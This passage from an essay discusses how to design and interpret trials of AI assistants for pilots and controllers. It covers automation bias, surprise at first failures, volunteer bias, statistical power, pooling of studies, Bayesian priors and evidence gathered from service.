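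Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, made that comparison with experienced, fully qualified controllers. They worked in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes, and had an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

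If the researchers had stopped after the first experiment, they would have had a success on both measures. Most trials of AI assistants have stopped at about that point. The second result is good evidence that an aid can make a controller miss something, but because it concerns one particular conflict, it is poor evidence of how often that would happen.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty decision aid. These findings seem to conflict with Procter and Rouncefield's 2025 and 2026 descriptions of British controllers who knew where their tools were weak. But those controllers had been caught out by particular errors and had heard about others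 from colleagues, neither of which happens in practice with a tool that never visibly fails.

### The first failure is different from the second

A pilot can be surprised by a tool's first error only once. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, measured the effect of such surprise by combining 26 simulation studies of unexpected events, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. The pilots had no warning, and many of the studies could collect only one observation from each pilot. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, although every event was clearly visible. They missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones.

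This creates a problem when a trial collects more data from the same pilots. If each pilot met five such events and missed them at those rates, the average miss rate would be 33%. But the rate that matters most for a rare failure in service is the 48% miss rate on the first event. Planting more errors per pilot makes the estimate more precise but moves it away from that rate.

The effect may be smaller for an adviser on a cockpit screen. Hooey and colleagues found it for events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of first events and 23% of later ones. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both, perhaps because pilots already expect instruments to fail. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of much the same data, adds that the 50% may be somewhat too high because many of those studies used a display that drew pilots'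 eyes down into the cockpit.

The pooled studies also show that obvious errors are much easier to catch than subtle ones. Some of the studies tested whether pilots noticed faulty instructions from air traffic control, which are probably the closest match to faulty advice from an assistant. When the instructions arrived only as text, pilots missed 54% of the impossible ones, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft. They missed 85% of those that were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway. A company could therefore greatly improve its result by planting a more obvious error. Experts with no stake in the tool should choose the error, and the published account should describe it in enough detail for readers to judge how hard it was to spot.

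*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, offers a better model for the order of events. People receive correct advice repeatedly before the aid fails, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In the diversion trial, this could mean ten sound recommendations before the error. Each pilot would still provide only one observation of what the company most wants to know, and the sessions would be more than twice as long.

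### Novelty, volunteers and the wish to please

Pilots pay unusual attention to a new tool. Some will test it out of curiosity and catch errors they would later miss, while others will follow it to find out what it can do. Because novelty can bias the result in either direction, a team can't correct for it by adding a safety margin, but the team can at least compare early runs with late ones, preferably after longer familiarisation than the 40 minutes in the diversion trial.

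Bias from relying on volunteers is harder to fix than a small sample, because recruiting more volunteers doesn't reduce it. Suppose 30% of an airline's pilots would volunteer, and 20% of those would follow the wrong advice, compared with 5% of their colleagues. The rate for the whole airline is 9.5%. A trial of 300 volunteers would probably find a rate of about 20%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 25%. That interval is much narrower than the one from the trial of 20, but it excludes the true rate. A trial could just as easily underestimate the rate if its volunteers were unusually skilled or sceptical. An airline could avoid most of this bias by choosing pilots at random from its roster and giving them paid time to take part.

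Participants usually know what the researchers hope to find. A pilot who has spent three hours with a friendly team may raise a rating from 4 to 5, and may even follow a recommendation because that seems to be the point of the exercise. Someone outside the development team could run the interviews and collect anonymous questionnaires. This would reduce bias in the ratings more than in the pilots' decisions, so the instructions should also make clear that rejecting advice is a normal part of the job.

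When a hidden researcher produces the tool's output, pilots are responding to an imitation of software that doesn't exist yet. The researcher understands the situation, makes sensible mistakes and may unconsciously help a pilot who hesitates. The software may be slower, or fail in ways no person would think of. In HAIKU's first startle trial, for example, the experimenters switched the assistant on at the right moment, so the trial could not show how pilots would feel about an assistant that switched itself on during an ordinary landing. A fixed script and fixed delays make the imitation more consistent, but they don't make it fail the way the software would.

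### Seven people and a drone

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, a July 2026 preprint by Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, illustrates how little the smallest trials can establish. It describes an assistant for people who supervise drones after a disaster, which uses an AI model that can interpret both images and text. Seven adults monitored a simulated drone mission and responded to prompts, once with ordinary control software alone and once with the assistant's guidance added. They had five minutes of training and about five minutes on the task.

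The participants rated three kinds of workload from 1 to 5. Mental demand averaged 1.43 with the assistant, compared with 2.29 without it. Effort averaged 1.43 compared with 2.43, and frustration 1.86 compared with 2.86. Participants rated their trust in the assistant at 4.64 out of 5, based on whether it seemed reliable and predictable.

All three workload ratings fell with the assistant, which is encouraging, but the mission was already easy without it. The seven whole-number ratings of mental demand without the assistant had an average of 2.29 and a median of 3, so at least two of them must have been 1, the lowest possible. Those people could not have reported lower demand with the assistant. Even if the other five all did, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Saha and colleagues also don't report the order of the two conditions. If the assistant always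 came second, practice could account for some of the improvement.

The trust rating is harder to use, because the paper reports no errors by the assistant and five minutes without a visible mistake is almost no evidence that it is reliable. If the assistant gave ten pieces of advice and all were correct, the upper limit for its error rate would still be 26%.

Saha and colleagues advise caution about their results and call for more participants and harder scenarios, such as low batteries and delayed communications. But in their conclusion they describe the evaluation as "demonstrating" lower workload and high trust. It would be fairer to say that the software worked in the simulation and that seven people with experience of fast computer games liked using it, which is a reasonable thing to learn from a first test of a prototype.

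### What small trials do well

The best argument for small trials is that they find serious design faults cheaply. A fault that affects 30% of pilots has an 83% chance of showing up among five pilots and is almost certain to show up among 20. In HAIKU's startle trial, none of the five pilots noticed the vibrating wristband during the emergencies. With 95% confidence, fewer than 45% of similar pilots would notice it under those conditions. That range is wide, but even 45% would be too low for a device meant to calm a startled pilot, so five pilots were enough to reveal the problem.

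A small trial can show that a tool has a serious problem much more easily than it can rule one out. If 10 of the 20 pilots had followed the diversion adviser's wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval would run from 27% to 73%, and the company could redesign the explanation without testing more pilots. Small trials are less reliable for finding rare faults. A fault that affects 5% of pilots has only a 23% chance of appearing in a trial of five pilots and a 64% chance in a trial of 20, and the team still has to recognise it when it appears.

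Defenders also point out that qualified pilots and controllers are scarce, which explains why trials are small but doesn't narrow the intervals. The exception is a trial that samples a large share of a tool's eventual users. If a tool is meant for a single control centre with 60 controllers, a random sample of 20 includes a third of them, and the usual margin of error shrinks by about 18%. The result then applies only to those 60 people, so a developer who wants to sell the tool elsewhere has to use the wider interval.

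Testing each pilot in both conditions requires far fewer participants than testing separate groups. Suppose NASA-TLX scores vary between pilots with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each pilot's two scores are correlated at 0.72. The differences between the two scores then have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and 20 pilots are enough to detect a 10-point effect. Detecting the same effect with separate groups would take 64 pilots in each, or 128 in total.

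Paired comparisons, which test each pilot in both conditions, don't work for questions about surprise, because a pilot who has seen the tool make an error can't be tested again as someone who hasn't. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people operating a simulated industrial process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some experienced the system missing a fault, while others were only warned that failures might happen. Such a comparison needs separate groups, and with 12 people in each, it has 80% power only for differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. That is almost twice the difference that a paired comparison of 20 people can detect.

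Agreement between several imperfect sources strengthens a finding when the sources could have gone wrong in different ways. If an interview, a questionnaire and a recording all cover the same five pilots, none of them can show what those pilots happen not to do. An examiner's report on the software, a simulator trial with a planted error and fieldwork at another company are much less likely to share a mistake. Researchers should also look for results that would contradict their conclusion. If pilots say they check the weather data and the simulator log shows that they opened it, the two sources support each other because the log could easily have shown that they did not.

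### Pooling trials and using earlier evidence

Combining small trials increases the number of pilots without running a new trial. Hooey and colleagues added up the events and the misses across studies, so that larger studies counted for more. In their example, 1 miss out of 5 and 30 out of 50 become 31 out of 55, or 56%, while averaging the two rates would give 40%.

The pooled miss rate for departures was 50%, but it came from one study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues sorted their data by five characteristics, such as phase of flight and type of display, which made 64 possible combinations, and several of these had no usable data. Because each study had its own pilots and scenarios, an apparent difference between displays may come from those instead. Many of the pilots were also flying alone in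 simulations of small private aircraft, so an airline crew might miss fewer events.

Rein and colleagues show how little pooling can settle when the studies differ. They pooled 34 comparisons from twelve studies to estimate how reliable an automated aid must be before people perform better with it than without it. Their best estimate was 65% correct, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found that automation made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used a similar task. Without those two studies, there would have been no threshold to estimate. The calculation also treated the 34 comparisons as separate although many came from the same studies, the same problem as with repeated runs, so the interval may be too narrow.

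Trials of AI assistants would be easier to pool if their teams agreed in advance to use the same workload questionnaire and scoring, plant one comparable error, and publish results for every pilot. Five trials with 20 pilots each would then provide 100 first encounters with a wrong recommendation. If no pilot accepted it, the upper limit on the acceptance rate would be about 3%. But that would be an average over five tools, and one of them could be much worse than the others.

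A Bayesian analysis uses earlier evidence more directly. It starts with a prior, a description of how plausible each rate is before the trial, and updates it with the results. If the company treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 2 acceptances out of 20 give a 95% range of about 3% to 30%, close to the ordinary interval. Managers also ask how likely a high rate is, and with this prior there is an 18% chance that more than one pilot in five would follow the wrong advice.

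A stronger prior changes the answer more than the trial does. An optimistic developer might start with a prior equivalent to having already seen 20 pilots, one of whom followed the wrong advice. After the trial, the developer's estimate is 7.5%. A sceptic who gives the same weight to the 32% miss rate from Hooey and colleagues would use the same trial of 20 pilots and reach 21%. Both calculations are correct, but the two disagree about whether noticing a warning light is relevant to judging a recommendation, and the analysis makes that disagreement visible. A company should therefore choose both priors before the trial and report the result under each.

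### Longer exposure and evidence from service

SafeTEAM's pilots had about three hours in the simulator, and MAHALO's controllers received advice in 18 short runs. Neither trial could show what operators would do after a month with the tool. The direct way to find out is to bring operators back several times, with the tool working normally until the last session.

Repeated sessions are expensive, and the key comparison needs separate groups. Suppose ten pilots meet the error in their first session and ten others in their sixth. If one pilot in the first group follows the wrong advice and six in the second do, over-reliance appears to have risen sharply with experience. But under a standard exact test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 5.7% of the time, so even this result would just miss the usual 5% threshold. Six sessions with 20 pilots would still be good for measuring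 gradual changes, such as whether pilots open the weather report less often over time, because each pilot can be compared with his or her own earlier behaviour.

In shadow operation, the tool runs on real flights or real traffic, but its advice is hidden from the people doing the work. Developers later compare the advice with what happened. They can collect thousands of cases this way, and 3,000 independent recommendations without a serious error would put the error rate below about 0.1%. A team needs this reliability figure to judge whether trust is calibrated. Shadow operation cannot measure trust, however, because nobody can follow or reject advice they don't see. Developers also need some way to decide which advice was right, because the operator's choice is not always the better one.

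Only monitoring after a tool is introduced can show how operators rely on it under normal conditions. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, cite the recommendation that developers define measures of trust and justified confidence during design, then keep assessing them in tests and in use. They also note that AI in cockpits and control rooms is still in research and development, so there is no record from live operations yet.

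When that record exists, it will contain few of the most important events. If an adviser is wrong once in 100 recommendations, it has to give about 30,000 before pilots have met 299 wrong ones. A large airline could reach that number within weeks with a tool that checks every approach, but it could take many years with a diversion adviser. Someone also has to discover that the advice was wrong, and a wrong recommendation that a pilot follows without consequences may leave no trace. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues considered using American accident reports for their analysis but found them unsuitable, because pilots had nearly always noticed the problem eventually and the flight data rarely showed when they had noticed it.

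Recurrent training could provide some of the evidence that a small trial cannot. Airline pilots already return to the simulator regularly, so the sample would not be limited to volunteers who like AI, and by then they would have months of experience with the tool. If an airline gave 300 of them one wrong recommendation each during a training session, it would have enough independent first encounters to test whether fewer than 1% of pilots miss the error, with little extra simulator time. The results would have to be anonymous, or pilots would treat the exercise as an examination. Pilots would also tell each other about the error, so the airline would need several versions of it and should check whether pilots trained in the last month catch it more often than those trained in the first.
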